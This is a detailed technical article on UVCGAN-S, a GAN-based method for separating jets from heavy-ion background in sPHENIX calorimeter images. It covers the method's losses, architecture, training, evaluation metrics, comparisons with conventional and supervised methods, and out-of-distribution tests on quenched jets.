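| Loss | What the program compares | Correct split known? | Weight (without the factors of ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Each output with a whole collection | No | 1 |
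| Cycle from a mixed image | The recombined image with the original | No | 10 |
| Cycle from separate images | The recovered background and jet with the originals | Yes | 10 and 100 |
| Identity, splitter | The same, after plain addition | Yes | Half the cycle weight |
| Identity, combiner | A mixed image before and after adding an empty jet | No | Half the cycle weight |

The weights do not show how much each loss contributes, because the losses differ in size. Go and colleagues say that the form of the identity losses had "minimal impact on final performance" for the sPHENIX images. The form may make little difference because the identity losses overlap with L_cycle,A. How much the known answers matter remains unclear, since the paper reports no run without the identity losses, and even such a run would still include L_cycle,A.

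Two further training runs would settle the question. One would omit both L_idt,S and L_cycle,A, so that the splitter never received a known answer. The other would train the same splitter on L_idt,S alone, which would also provide a benchmark that the paper lacks. Go and colleagues consider a direct comparison with existing supervised networks infeasible because those networks also correct for the energy that the detector misses. A splitter trained only on sums of calorimeter images would not make that correction, so it could be compared fairly with the self-learning method.

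The adversarial losses probably still contribute something, even in simulation. The expected value of a loss based on absolute differences is smallest at the median of the possible answers. Suppose a 1 GeV tower at the edge of a jet belongs entirely to the jet in 40% of similar images and entirely to the background in the other 60%. Assigning it to the background every time gives the smallest expected loss, so the jets would systematically lose soft fragments. D_A1 can learn that jets without such fragments are unusual, which should push the splitter to keep some of them.

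Researchers who separate sounds in recordings use these terms differently. *Unsupervised Sound Separation Using Mixture Invariant Training* (2020) classifies training on "synthetic mixtures created by adding up isolated ground-truth sources" as supervised. Its own method, MixIT, needs no isolated sounds. It adds together two recordings that each contain unknown sounds, then trains a network to split the sum into several outputs that can be regrouped into the two original recordings. The equivalent for jets would be to add two gold-gold images together and train without any separate jets or backgrounds.

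*Sparse, Efficient, and Semantic Mixture Invariant Training* (2021) reports that MixIT tends to over-separate when trained without isolated sounds, and that including some supervised examples reduces the problem. If MixIT were applied to jets, nothing would also define which output is the jet. UVCGAN-S avoids both problems because it has examples of jets and background.

By the standards of that field, UVCGAN-S is semi-supervised, because some of its losses use sums with known parts and others use mixtures without answers. In the 2020 paper, adding echoing recordings without answers to the training improved the separation of speech in echoing rooms, because those recordings resembled the final task more closely than the artificial mixtures did. The published tests of UVCGAN-S cannot show such a benefit, because their two kinds of mixture have the same origin. It could appear only with recorded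 collisions, or with simulated ones where the mixed images are not simple sums.

The team has also called the method "self-supervised" rather than "unsupervised" (Go, 2025, *sPHENIX Novel Jet Background Subtraction and Full Detector Simulation*). "Self-supervised" usually means that a program creates the correct answers from the data itself, which describes L_idt,S better than "unsupervised" does.

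### The generators

The splitter and the combiner have nearly the same structure, and each has about 32 million adjustable parameters. Both are U-Nets with a vision transformer in the middle, a combination the team had developed for translating photographs.

The first half of a U-Net shrinks the image in stages and describes each remaining position with more numbers at each stage, here 96, then 192, then 384. The second half enlarges the image again. Shortcuts carry detail from each stage of the first half to the matching stage of the second. Without them, the network would have to reconstruct every tower's energy from a coarse summary.

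The transformer works on the smallest version of the image. It has 12 blocks, each with six attention heads, which make separate comparisons between positions. A calorimeter image is small enough for the transformer to compare every position with every other, whereas DeepSub restricts attention to small windows to save computation. Comparing all positions could help with collective flow, which raises the background on opposite sides of the detector at once.

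The transformer in *UVCGAN v2* also processes one extra list of numbers, the style token, which does not correspond to any position. By the end of the 12 blocks it contains a summary of the whole image. For each layer in the second half of the U-Net, the network converts this summary into a set of scale factors s and multiplies the layer's filter weights w by them:

w′ = s × w.

It then divides the weights for each output feature by √(Σw′² + ε), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, to keep the size of the output stable. The filters change from image to image. For jets, the style token could play a role similar to ρ in the Area Method, because the filters could adapt to whether a collision has 800 or 1,400 GeV of background. Nobody has published an analysis of what the style token contains in UVCGAN-S.

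The evidence for this generator comes from photographs. In a test that turned pictures of men into pictures of women, the full network had an FID of 4.7. FID measures how far the set of generated images is from the set of real ones, so lower is better. Removing the style token and the adjustable filters raised the FID to 8.1. Removing the other improvements to the discriminator or the training raised it only to 5.5 or 5.6.

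FID measures only realism, however, and a physicist also needs the extracted jet to match the collision it came from. When the Brookhaven team translated cats into dogs, the second version of UVCGAN produced more realistic images than the first but preserved less of the original picture by most of their measures. For jets, the cycle loss and the known answers have to keep the output faithful to the input.

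Go and colleagues made one change to fit the smaller calorimeter images, which have only 1,536 pixels. They removed the first layer of filters, which had prepared photographs of 65,536 pixels for the U-Net.

### Why stronger discriminators help

The discriminators changed more than the generators. UVCGAN v2 had a shallow discriminator for each collection, and Go and colleagues replaced it with a deeper network of about 20 million parameters. Its four levels have 64, 128, 256 and 512 features, with three residual blocks per level. A residual block adds its result to its input, which makes deep networks easier to train. The deeper discriminators improved the separation significantly, though the paper does not quantify the improvement.

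The same discriminators made the ordinary CycleGAN fail completely, probably because they detected the background hidden in the extracted jets. In UVCGAN-S, the background has its own channel, so a correct split can satisfy D_A0, D_A1 and the cycle loss all at once. A more sensitive discriminator therefore only makes it harder to leave background in the jet or parts of the jet in the background.

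UVCGAN-S should therefore need less tuning than ordinary CycleGAN, although Go and colleagues tested it with only one detector and one class of collisions. Weak jets may remain difficult for D_A0. HIJING backgrounds contain minijets, so a background channel that still includes a weak jet can look normal.

The team also replaced the squared adversarial loss with a hinge loss. In its usual form, the discriminator minimizes

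mean of max(0, 1 − D(real)) + mean of max(0, 1 + D(generated)),

and the generator tries to raise D(generated). The squared version trains the discriminator to give real images a score of exactly 1. If it gives one a score of 3, it is right about the image but has a loss of (3 − 1)² = 4. The hinge loss in that case is zero, so training concentrates on images that the discriminator still gets wrong or finds difficult. Go and colleagues report that this improved the results further, again without a figure.

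### The training run and the code

The two generators and three discriminators have about 124 million parameters in total. Only the splitter is needed after training, so applying UVCGAN-S uses about a quarter of them.

Go and colleagues trained the network for 400 epochs on NVIDIA A6000 graphics processors, which took about 120 hours. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, was 0.00005. Each adjustment used a batch of four images from each collection. This was larger than in the team's earlier work, and the increase made training more stable.

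Each of the 400 epochs was probably shorter than a full pass through the training data, which is what an epoch usually means. A full pass through the 633,000 mixed images in batches of four takes about 158,000 steps, so completing 400 passes in 120 hours would require almost 150 steps per second. Torbunov and colleagues limited an epoch to 2,000 steps in their work on simulating whole collisions. With the same limit, training UVCGAN-S would have used each mixed image about five times, for a total of 3.2 million draws.

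The team has published the code for UVCGAN-S, including the training script for the sPHENIX images and a toy problem in which the network separates blurred mixtures of cat and dog pictures. The toy problem needs a trained combiner because the two parts do not simply add up to a blurred mixture. Researchers with a different separation problem can start from the toy script and replace its three collections with their own. The choice of identity loss could matter more for them than it did for sPHENIX, because adding a random pair of images would no longer produce a realistic mixture.

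### Why a GAN and not a diffusion model

The team's own results might seem to favour a different kind of network. Torbunov and colleagues compared a GAN with a diffusion model, the type behind many popular image generators, as a fast substitute for HIJING and GEANT4. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the program mixes an image x₀ with random noise ε,

x_t = √ᾱ_t × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) × ε,

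where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises, and the network learns to predict ε. To generate an image, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little of it at each step.

The diffusion model reproduced both the tower energies and their fluctuations within an event to a few percent, except where examples were rare. The GAN got the fluctuations wrong, especially the rare high energies. When Torbunov and colleagues trained each model five times from different random starting points, the diffusion model gave nearly the same results each time, but the GAN's varied considerably. They concluded that the GAN's images were too poor to use.

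The GAN took 0.42 milliseconds per event on a graphics processor, compared with 1.34 seconds for the diffusion model, because the diffusion model runs its network 8,000 times for each image. A million events would take 7 minutes with the GAN and more than 15 days with the diffusion model. Reducing the 8,000 runs to 2,000 hardly affected the quality, but the GAN would still be about 800 times faster. The generators of UVCGAN-S are larger than that GAN and therefore slower, but the splitter also needs only one pass per image.

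The GAN's poor results do not necessarily apply to separation. A network that simulates a collision from random numbers has to generate the background fluctuations itself, and whether they vary by the correct amount depends entirely on what it has learned. A splitter receives an image that already contains the fluctuations and only has to divide each tower's energy between jet and background. If its two channels add up to the input, the total is right in every tower.

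The simulating GAN was also trained differently from UVCGAN-S. It learned only from a discriminator, which assesses whether an image as a whole is realistic, while the cycle and identity losses of UVCGAN-S compare individual towers. It also used a different network, a standard 2015 design without attention, so its failure may be due as much to that design as to the limits of GANs in general.

The instability is harder to dismiss because UVCGAN-S also trains generators against discriminators. Go and colleagues suggest training several copies from different starting points and using the spread of their results to estimate the uncertainty. They do not report the size of this spread.

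There are also reasons to prefer a cycle-consistent GAN to a diffusion model. *UVCGAN v2* notes that diffusion methods for unpaired translation often train only on images of the target kind and preserve content by keeping the output's pixels close to the input's. This is a poor fit for jets, because the correct jet image differs from the mixed image by about 1,000 GeV. On photographs, UVCGAN v2 also produced more realistic images than the best diffusion method it was compared with, with an FID of 17.7 against 30.6 for one set of portraits. That comparison dates from 2023, and diffusion methods have improved since.

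A diffusion model could still have an advantage for separation, because it could generate many possible jets from the same mixed image. The random sums behind L_idt,S would be enough to train it. If a tower at the edge of the jet had 1 GeV in some of these jets and nothing in others, a physicist would know that its energy was uncertain. UVCGAN-S returns a single split and does not indicate which towers are uncertain.

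## Measuring whether the separation worked

Go and colleagues tested the trained network on the 200,000 mixed images they had kept out of training. They ran the anti-kT algorithm on both the jet image that UVCGAN-S extracted and the true jet image, then compared the jets it found. Physicists call agreement between the two sets of jets "closure". They used the Area Method and ICS as benchmarks.

The "true" jet in these tests is the jet as the calorimeters would have registered it without background. The tests therefore measure only how well the method subtracts the background, not the 20–30% of pT that the calorimeters typically miss. They include only jets whose centre lies within |η| < 0.6, so that even a circle of radius 0.5 fits inside the image, which ends at |η| = 1.1.

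The results in this section are for ordinary PYTHIA jets in HIJING backgrounds, the combination the network was trained on. This is the easiest case for the network. The team tested quenched jets separately.

### Position

A jet's position is the direction of its axis, roughly the average position of its towers weighted by pT. Background left on one side of the jet shifts the axis towards that side. For example, 5 GeV of background 0.4 from the centre of a 20 GeV jet moves the axis by 5 × 0.4 / 25 = 0.08, almost the width of a tower.

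The error for each jet is

Δη = η_sub − η_real,

where "sub" is the jet after subtraction and "real" is the true jet. Leftover background is as likely to be on one side as on the other, so the errors average out to about zero for all three methods. To compare their accuracy, Go and colleagues use the root mean square,

RMS = √(mean of Δη²),

which counts errors in both directions.

For jets with R = 0.5, the RMS was up to 40% smaller with UVCGAN-S than with the conventional methods. The errors in azimuth followed the same pattern. For R = 0.2, where there is much less background to shift the axis, the three methods were about equally accurate.

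Physicists need accurate jet positions because the two jets from a hard scattering leave in nearly opposite directions, and scattering in the plasma could deflect one of them slightly. A deflection smaller than the position error is hard to detect. An inaccurate jet axis also distorts any measure of how widely the jet's energy is spread around that axis.

### Momentum

For momentum, the test uses the ratio

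response = pT,sub / pT,real,

which is 1 for a perfect subtraction. The average response shows whether a method systematically removes too much background or too little. Its standard deviation, called the resolution, shows how much the result varies from jet to jet. According to the slides by Li, the average response for R = 0.5 was close to 1 at every pT, so the main improvement is in the resolution.

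Go and colleagues report that the momentum resolution for R = 0.5 improved by "up to 100%". Li's slides explain that the standard deviation fell by a factor of about two, so the old spread was 100% larger than the new one. The 40% improvement for position is instead a reduction from the old spread. By that measure, the momentum spread fell by up to 50%.

Random cones in recorded sPHENIX data, extrapolated to R = 0.5, suggested a spread of about 7.5 GeV after the Area Method, or 25% of the pT of a 30 GeV jet. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of 30 GeV jets would be measured at between 22.5 and 37.5 GeV. Halving the spread would narrow that range to about 26 to 34 GeV. These numbers are illustrative and are not results from the paper. "Up to" means that the improvement is smaller at some momenta.

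Halving the spread is especially helpful because weak jets are much more common than strong ones. If the number of jets falls as 1/pT⁸, as in the earlier example, there are ten times as many jets at 22.5 GeV as at 30 GeV. An upward error of one standard deviation moves some of these into the 30 GeV range, where they can outnumber the jets that belong there. With half the spread, an error of one standard deviation moves jets up from 26.25 GeV, where there are only about three times as many as at 30 GeV, so there is much less to correct by unfolding.

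For narrow jets (R = 0.2), UVCGAN-S performed as well as the conventional methods or slightly better. The background under these jets fluctuates much less, so there is less room for improvement.

Some later descriptions are less accurate about where these results come from. *Precision QCD with the Electron-Ion Collider* (2026), a report on the physics of RHIC's successor, correctly gives the improvement as up to a factor of two on simulated images. But it also describes UVCGAN-S as learning "directly from unlabeled experimental data", which is still only planned.

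### Lost jets and fake jets

The position and momentum tests require a recovered jet to compare with the true one. Sometimes there isn't one, because the subtraction removed too much energy. At other times there is a recovered jet where no true jet exists, usually because a cluster of background was left behind. To count these cases, Go and colleagues pair up true and recovered jets by position. Two jets match if the distance between their axes is less than

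0.75 × R,

which is 0.15 for R = 0.2 and 0.375 for R = 0.5. They then calculate

efficiency = true jets with a match / all true jets,

fake rate = recovered jets without a match / all recovered jets.

Suppose 100 images contain 100 true jets. A method finds 95 jets, 90 of which match true jets. Its efficiency is 90%, and its fake rate is 5/95, or about 5%.

The matching distance is several times larger than the typical position error, so a slightly misplaced jet still counts as found. But a fake jet can land near a true one by chance. For R = 0.5, the matching circle covers about 6% of the region with |η| < 0.6, so a fake at a random position has roughly a 6% chance of matching a given true jet. This makes methods that produce many fakes look slightly more efficient than they are, which, if anything, understates the advantage of UVCGAN-S.

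The rule as described does not require the two jets to have similar momenta. A 15 GeV jet that is reconstructed at 30 GeV still counts as found, and the error appears only in the momentum test. The efficiency and fake rate are therefore incomplete measures of the separation without the resolution.

For R = 0.5, the team has published three sets of results:

| Source | Jet pT | Efficiency: conventional | Efficiency: UVCGAN-S | Fake rate: conventional | Fake rate: UVCGAN-S |
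|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, first version | About 20 GeV | Under 90% | About 97% | About 16% | About 3% |
| Seminar slides, November 2025 | Not stated | 88% | 99% | 13% | 1% |
| Paper, revised version | About 14 GeV | Under 74% | About 92% | About 84% | About 6% |

The two versions of the paper are consistent because they describe jets with different transverse momentum (pT). Jets with lower pT are harder to find and easier for background to imitate, so every method does worse at 14 GeV than at 20 GeV. The figures from Go's seminar are harder to compare with these results because they don't include a pT.

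At 14 GeV, a fake rate of 84% means about five fake jets for every real one, while 6% means about one fake for every 16 real ones. Some of this difference comes from the choice of test jets. The 30 GeV minimum in PYTHIA leaves few true jets in the images at 14 GeV, so even a moderate number of fakes gives a high fake rate, and chance clusters of background become more common as pT falls.

The paper gives the horizontal axis of its fake-rate plot as the pT of the true jet, but a fake jet has no corresponding true jet. The axis may instead show the recovered pT. If so, the efficiency at 14 GeV describes jets that truly had 14 GeV, while the fake rate at 14 GeV describes jets that had 14 GeV after the subtraction.

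For R = 0.2, the main text and appendix of the revised paper give slightly different numbers. The main text gives an efficiency of about 99.5% and a fake rate that falls from about 2% to about 0.6%, while the appendix gives an efficiency above 99.7% and a fake rate below 0.4% for every method at all momenta. The appendix figures are the same in the first version, so the team may have updated only the main text. In either case, all the methods find nearly every narrow jet in the test, and UVCGAN-S has at most a small advantage.

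### Fake jets when real jets are rare

Every test image contains a hard scattering, but most real gold-gold collisions do not produce a strong jet. This difference hardly affects the efficiency, which counts only true jets, but it strongly affects the fake rate, because background can produce a fake jet in any collision.

*Jet-Underlying Event Separation Method for Heavy Ion Collisions* (Hanks, Sickles and colleagues, 2012) estimates how rare jets are at RHIC. (Go and colleagues cite this paper for the iterative part of their ICS benchmark.) In a typical year, a detector could sample about 50 billion gold-gold collisions. The most central fifth, or 10 billion collisions, would contain about 10 million jets above 20 GeV (one per 1,000 collisions) and 1 million above 30 GeV (one per 10,000). These momenta are before calorimeter losses, so a jet measured at 20 GeV corresponds to one of roughly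 27 GeV in this estimate.

To see how this changes the fake rate, suppose the number of fakes per collision stays the same while real jets become K times rarer than in the test. If F is the fake rate in the test, the new one is

F′ = F / [F + (1 − F) / K].

With a fake rate of 3%, for example, 100 recovered jets include 97 real ones and 3 fakes. If real jets are 1,000 times rarer, the same number of collisions yields 0.097 real jets on average, but still 3 fakes, so 97% of the recovered jets are fake. Here is the same calculation for both fake rates at 20 GeV:

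| Real jets | Conventional methods | UVCGAN-S |
|---|---|---|
| As common as in the test | 16% | 3% |
| 10 times rarer | 66% | 24% |
| 100 times rarer | 95% | 76% |
| 1,000 times rarer | 99.5% | 97% |

UVCGAN-S still produces about six times fewer fakes per real jet for any K. But even with a low fake rate in the published test, most of the 20 GeV jets it finds in an unselected sample of real collisions could be fake.

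The table is not a prediction, because the number of fakes per collision may change. Some of the unmatched jets in the test could be fragments of a true jet that the subtraction broke in two, and these would disappear if the collision had no jet. But the network might produce more fakes in images without a jet, since its mixed training images all had one. A few fakes may also be HIJING's own jets, but at the rates Hanks and colleagues estimated, only about one background image in 1,000 would contain one above 20 GeV.

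Hanks and colleagues avoided this problem by using two samples. They measured the momentum resolution by adding a pair of PYTHIA jets to every HIJING collision, much as Go and colleagues did. They counted fakes in 750 million HIJING collisions with no added jets, so that jets occurred at HIJING's natural rate. They assumed a perfect detector and subtracted the background with an iterative method that allows for collective flow.

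In the most central tenth of these collisions, fakes outnumbered real jets below about 18 GeV for R = 0.2, 25 GeV for R = 0.3 and 30 GeV for R = 0.4. The trend suggests that this threshold would be higher for R = 0.5. For R = 0.2, an estimated 21% of the jets recovered between 15 and 20 GeV were genuine, compared with 75% between 20 and 25 GeV. These numbers are for a conventional method, and nobody has published the equivalent for UVCGAN-S.

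The number of fake jets depends on how a fake is defined. Hanks and colleagues counted a recovered jet as real if there was a true jet of at least 5 GeV within a distance of 0.25, and they call this limit arbitrary. A true jet of 4 GeV that sits on a large fluctuation and comes out at 40 GeV can reasonably be called a fake, while a 20 GeV jet that comes out at 18 GeV is clearly real. There is no natural boundary between these cases, so fake rates from different papers are not directly comparable.

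Physicists can also reject fakes after the subtraction, for example by requiring an energetic particle in the jet or an energetic photon on the opposite side. The first requirement favours jets that kept a hard core, which may be the ones that the plasma changed least. If UVCGAN-S produces fewer fakes, physicists could loosen this requirement and keep more quenched jets.

### Six measures of internal structure

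A method can get a jet's pT right and still assign the energy to the wrong towers. Go and colleagues therefore compared six measures of internal structure for jets with R = 0.4 and a pT of 20 to 30 GeV. They used only ICS as the benchmark, because the Area Method corrects only the jet's total pT.

Two of the measures describe how the jet splits into branches. The Soft Drop algorithm regroups the jet's towers by angle, merging the closest ones first, and then undoes the merging one step at a time. At each step it compares the two branches. If the weaker one has too small a share of the pT, often less than 10%, the algorithm drops it and continues along the stronger one. It stops at the first split where both branches are strong enough. The momentum sharing fraction is the weaker branch's share of that split,

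z_g = min(pT,1, pT,2) / (pT,1 + pT,2),

and the groomed radius, r_g, is the distance ΔR between the two branches.

Girth measures how widely the energy is spread around the axis:

g = (1 / pT,jet) × Σ pT,i ΔR_i,

where the sum is over the jet's towers and ΔR_i is the distance of tower i from the axis. The mass comes from the jet's total energy E and total momentum p,

m² = E² − p²,

in units where the speed of light is 1. Each tower counts as a massless particle here, so a jet whose energy all went in exactly the same direction would have no mass. The more the directions differ, the greater the mass.

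The last two measures describe how the jet shares its momentum among its constituents. The leading fraction is the share of the strongest one,

z_leading = pT,leading / pT,jet,

and the fragmentation variable,

ξ = ln(pT,jet / pT,constituent),

has a value for every constituent. It is small for strong constituents and large for weak ones. In these images the constituents are towers, not particles.

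A jet with three towers shows how sensitive these measures are to background. Suppose there is a 16 GeV tower on the axis, a 3 GeV tower at a distance of 0.1 on one side and a 1 GeV tower at 0.3 on the other. The jet's pT is 20 GeV, and its girth is

g = (16 × 0 + 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.3) / 20 = 0.030.

Now suppose the subtraction leaves 1 GeV of background above the axis and 1 GeV below it, both at a distance of 0.3. The axis stays where it was, but the girth becomes

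g = (0.6 + 2 × 1 × 0.3) / 22 = 0.055.

The other measures change as follows, with a Soft Drop limit of 10%:

| Measure | True jet | With 2 GeV of background |
|---|---|---|
| pT | 20 GeV | 22 GeV |
| Girth | 0.030 | 0.055 |
| Mass | 1.5 GeV | 2.6 GeV |
| Leading fraction | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| ξ of the strongest tower | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Momentum sharing | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Groomed radius | 0.10 | 0.10 |

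The two weak background towers cause a 10% error in the pT, but they raise the girth by 82% and the mass by 66%, because girth and mass give extra weight to energy far from the axis. Momentum sharing and the groomed radius do not change, because Soft Drop discards both background towers along with the jet's own 1 GeV tower.

Soft Drop does not remove larger clumps of leftover background. If the subtraction leaves 3 GeV in a single tower at a distance of 0.3, that tower has 14% of the pT at its split and passes the limit, so the algorithm stops there and never reaches the true split. Momentum sharing changes only from 0.16 to 0.14, but the groomed radius triples from 0.1 to 0.3. Such false splits can occur in real lead-lead collisions because constituent subtraction cannot correct local background fluctuations, according to *Probing jet quenching via the correlation of groomed jet substructure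 observables*.

In the tests by Go and colleagues, UVCGAN-S reproduced the true distributions of all six measures much more closely than ICS did. ICS produced too few jets with low momentum sharing, and its distributions of mass and girth were too broad. The shortage could arise because ICS removes weak towers first, which would weaken the smaller branch of an uneven split until Soft Drop discards it.

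In the DeepSub study by Qureshi and Kunnawalkam Elayavalli, ICS made a different error: its jets were too narrow. It produced almost twice the correct number of jets with a girth below 0.075 and only a tenth of the correct number at 0.25. That study used jets above 100 GeV, individual particles instead of towers, and shorter maximum distances in ICS. The errors of ICS evidently depend on the jets and the settings, so a large improvement over ICS in one test does not imply the same improvement in another.

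A method can reproduce the true distribution of a measure and still get individual jets wrong. If one jet has a girth of 0.05 and another has 0.15, swapping the two values leaves the distribution unchanged. Go and colleagues therefore also plotted the difference between the recovered and true values for each jet. With UVCGAN-S, these differences were smaller and more closely centred on zero for all six measures. But they give no summary figures for this improvement, although they do for position and momentum. They also show results for only one jet radius and one pT range, leaving out jets with R = 0.5, where the gains in the other tests were largest.

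### The missing comparison with supervised networks

In its announcement, Brookhaven National Laboratory claims only that UVCGAN-S distinguishes jets from background more effectively than conventional methods. The simulated tests support this for two such methods. The paper does not directly compare UVCGAN-S with a supervised network, so the tests do not show which is better.

The first version of the paper did not compare UVCGAN-S with existing supervised networks, on the grounds that those networks also correct for the calorimeter losses, so judging both against the same true pT would put one side at a disadvantage. The revised version omits this explanation but still has no comparison.

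The reason applies to networks that predict a corrected pT, at least when their training includes a detector simulation, but not to DeepSub. Its mixed and correct images both leave out the detector, so the network learns only to remove the background. The same would be true if the images came from a calorimeter.

Training DeepSub on the sPHENIX images would not be difficult. UVCGAN-S already trains on random sums of jets and backgrounds, which could serve as matched pairs, and the images divide evenly into DeepSub's windows. DeepSub has 11.5 million parameters, about a third as many as the UVCGAN-S splitter, and Qureshi and Kunnawalkam Elayavalli have published its code.

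Another reason to avoid DeepSub, given in Go's seminar slides, is that supervised learning makes the result depend on the simulation. This may be a good reason to prefer UVCGAN-S for real data, but it does not justify leaving DeepSub out of a simulated test. Comparing the two methods on ordinary and quenched jets would show whether the dependence is a problem in practice. If DeepSub were as accurate as UVCGAN-S on ordinary jets but worse on quenched ones, that would be strong evidence for the team's approach.

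There is no evidence yet that UVCGAN-S measures the momentum of ordinary jets more accurately than a supervised network would. *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* notes that supervised networks also outperform the standard methods in simulation. The networks of Haake and Loizides, Stewart and Putschke, and the ALICE Collaboration all roughly halved the spread of the Area Method's momentum errors, as UVCGAN-S did at best. The studies used different collisions, jet radii and definitions of the true pT, so their similar results can't establish whether the methods are equally good.

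## Testing on jets altered by the plasma

UVCGAN-S trains only on ordinary jets, and the discriminator D_A1 learns to reject images that don't resemble them. The splitter could therefore learn to make every jet look ordinary, which would erase the quenching that physicists want to measure.

Suppose ordinary jets have an average girth of 0.10 and quenched jets have an average of 0.08. A network that moved every jet's girth halfway towards the ordinary average would still return an average of 0.10 for ordinary jets, but it would return 0.09 for quenched ones. The measured effect of quenching would be halved, and the average for ordinary jets would not reveal the error.

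Go and colleagues therefore applied the network to quenched jets from JEWEL without retraining it. Machine-learning researchers call this an out-of-distribution test, because the test images differ systematically from the training images.

### How JEWEL simulates quenching

JEWEL takes the initial hard scattering from an older version of PYTHIA. As the jet develops, its quarks and gluons collide with those of a simulated plasma. *Improved background subtraction and a fresh look at jet sub-structure in JEWEL* (Milhano and Zapp, 2022) explains that a collision can deflect a jet particle and may also make it radiate a gluon. A new gluon takes time to separate from its parent, so when several emissions are possible, JEWEL carries out the one that forms fastest. PYTHIA then turns the surviving quarks and gluons into hadrons.

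JEWEL simulates only the jet and the plasma particles it hits. Go and colleagues generated jets with JEWEL's default settings for the most central 10% of collisions, passed them through the full simulation of the sPHENIX detector and embedded them in HIJING backgrounds, which supplied the rest of the collision.

Physicists can run JEWEL with or without the recoil particles that the jet knocks out of the plasma. Go and colleagues ran it without them.

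This choice affects the properties of the simulated quenched jets. Kunnawalkam Elayavalli and Zapp (2017), in *Medium response in JEWEL and its impact on jet shape observables*, compared the two modes for simulated lead-lead collisions, mostly with jets above 100 GeV. Without recoil, the quenched jets had lower mass and girth than ordinary jets, and their highest-momentum particles carried a larger share of the total momentum. Part of the reason is that wide jets lose more energy than narrow ones, so they are more likely to fall below the minimum pT and drop out of the sample.

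### Results without retraining

The position errors were very similar to those for ordinary jets. UVCGAN-S also found more true jets and produced fewer fakes than the conventional methods, especially for large radii. Go and colleagues call the momentum resolution "excellent" but give no summary figures for any of these results.

They make a weaker claim about the momentum scale, meaning the average response, which they describe as better than or comparable to that of the conventional methods. A bias in the average can matter even when the resolution is good. If the average response were 2% too low and the number of jets fell as 1/pT⁸, the count at a given pT would be roughly 15% too low.

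Matching the older methods is still a respectable result for a network trained on ordinary jets. Li and colleagues' supervised network had a larger average error than those methods on quenched jets with recoil.

Go and colleagues tested the jets' internal structure with the same jet radius, pT range and six measures as for ordinary jets. The true JEWEL distributions differed markedly from the PYTHIA ones. On all six measures, the jets that UVCGAN-S extracted followed the JEWEL distributions closely, and more closely than those from ICS did. The network therefore did not simply replace quenched jets with ordinary ones. For ordinary jets, the researchers also report the error in each measure jet by jet, but for JEWEL they report only whole distributions, in which errors on individual jets can cancel.

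### Has the network learned the background?

Go and colleagues conclude that background subtraction is an "emergent property" of the network, which separates signal from background whatever the jet looks like. Li writes in the slides that "the network learns the background, not the jet", and infers that physics models should introduce minimal bias into the measures that physicists use to determine q̂, a number that describes how strongly the plasma scatters a fast quark or gluon.

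"Emergent" usually describes an ability that nobody trained for directly. The splitter's ability to separate backgrounds from jets unlike those in training could be emergent in this sense. Subtraction itself is not, because several of the losses train the splitter to separate jets from backgrounds, and two of them compare its output with known PYTHIA jets.

There is also a reason to doubt that any network could learn only the background. Most of the fluctuation under a jet comes from chance, so measurements elsewhere in the image cannot predict it. To halve the spread of the Area Method, a network has to judge which energy inside the circle looks like part of a jet, and that depends on what it expects jets to look like. For a single tower with total energy x, the probability that the jet contributed s is proportional to

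P_jet(s) × P_background(x − s).

Even if the network knows the second factor perfectly, it still needs the first.

Here is an invented example. A tower at the edge of a jet contains 1.5 GeV. Either it is all background, or 1 GeV came from the jet and 0.5 GeV from the background. Suppose a background of 0.5 GeV is three times as common as one of 1.5 GeV. The answer then depends on how often the jet puts 1 GeV in such a tower:

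| Kind of jet | Edge towers with 1 GeV from the jet | Chance that this tower is one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 14% |
| Quenched, without recoil | 3% | 8% |
| Quenched, with recoil | 20% | 43% |

A network that had learned the 14% from ordinary jets would assign about 0.05 GeV too much energy per tower of this kind in quenched jets without recoil, and about 0.29 GeV too little in quenched jets with recoil. It could therefore do well in a test without recoil and still be badly biased in one with recoil.

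Supervised networks have also shown much less bias on quenched jets without recoil than on those with recoil. Good results on JEWEL without recoil therefore do not show that UVCGAN-S is less biased than a supervised network.

The test may also be easier than "out-of-distribution" suggests. Suppose half of all ordinary jets are narrow, with a girth of 0.05, and half are wide, with a girth of 0.15. If quenching removes wide jets until 80% of those left are narrow, the average girth falls from 0.10 to 0.07. The distribution has changed a lot, but the training data for a network trained on ordinary jets already includes both kinds. JEWEL also changes the jets that remain, and Go and colleagues do not report how much of the difference comes from this and how much from the removal of jets. They mention a "shift and broadening" of the distributions, which could mean greater variety among the jets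 rather than wider jets.

If the network has learned the background and not the jet, its results should depend even more on how realistic the background is. The JEWEL test changed the jets but kept the HIJING backgrounds, so it could not detect errors caused by an unrealistic background.

The results provide good evidence that UVCGAN-S tolerates the changes that one simulator makes to the core of a jet. They provide much less evidence about how it handles soft energy far from the core, the hardest part of a quenched jet to distinguish from background.

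### The wake of a jet

A jet loses energy to the plasma, which moves in response, and physicists call this response a wake. A fast quark drags some of the plasma along and leaves a region with less plasma behind it. After the plasma breaks up into hadrons, there should be extra soft particles around the jet and a shortage of them in the opposite direction, called a diffusion wake.

Theorists predicted the diffusion wake more than 20 years ago, but the signal is small and other effects of the jet easily hide it. *Observation of the jet diffusion wake using dijets in heavy ion collisions* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) reports the first observation of the wake, using lead-lead collisions recorded in 2018 by CMS, one of the large detectors at the LHC.

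The collaboration selected pairs of jets that left in nearly opposite azimuthal directions, one above 130 GeV and the other above 50 GeV. Each jet should cause a shortage of particles on the other jet's side. If both jets have the same η, the other jet's particles hide this shortage. The collaboration therefore used pairs with different η, so that the shortage caused by the weaker jet would appear beside the stronger one. It then subtracted the particle distribution for pairs with nearly the same η, which removes most of the stronger jet, and compared the result with proton-proton collisions.

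For charged particles with a pT of 1 to 2 GeV in the most central 30% of collisions, the shortage was more than five standard deviations from zero, the usual threshold for claiming an observation. It was smaller in more glancing collisions and for particles of 2 to 4 GeV. An earlier CMS paper, *Evidence of medium response to hard probes using correlations of Z bosons* (2025), used collisions that produce a Z boson, a heavy particle that is not affected by the strong force. Collisions with a Z boson and a jet are much rarer than those with two jets, and CERN's *In the wake of partons* says that the signal was too weak to confirm the effect.

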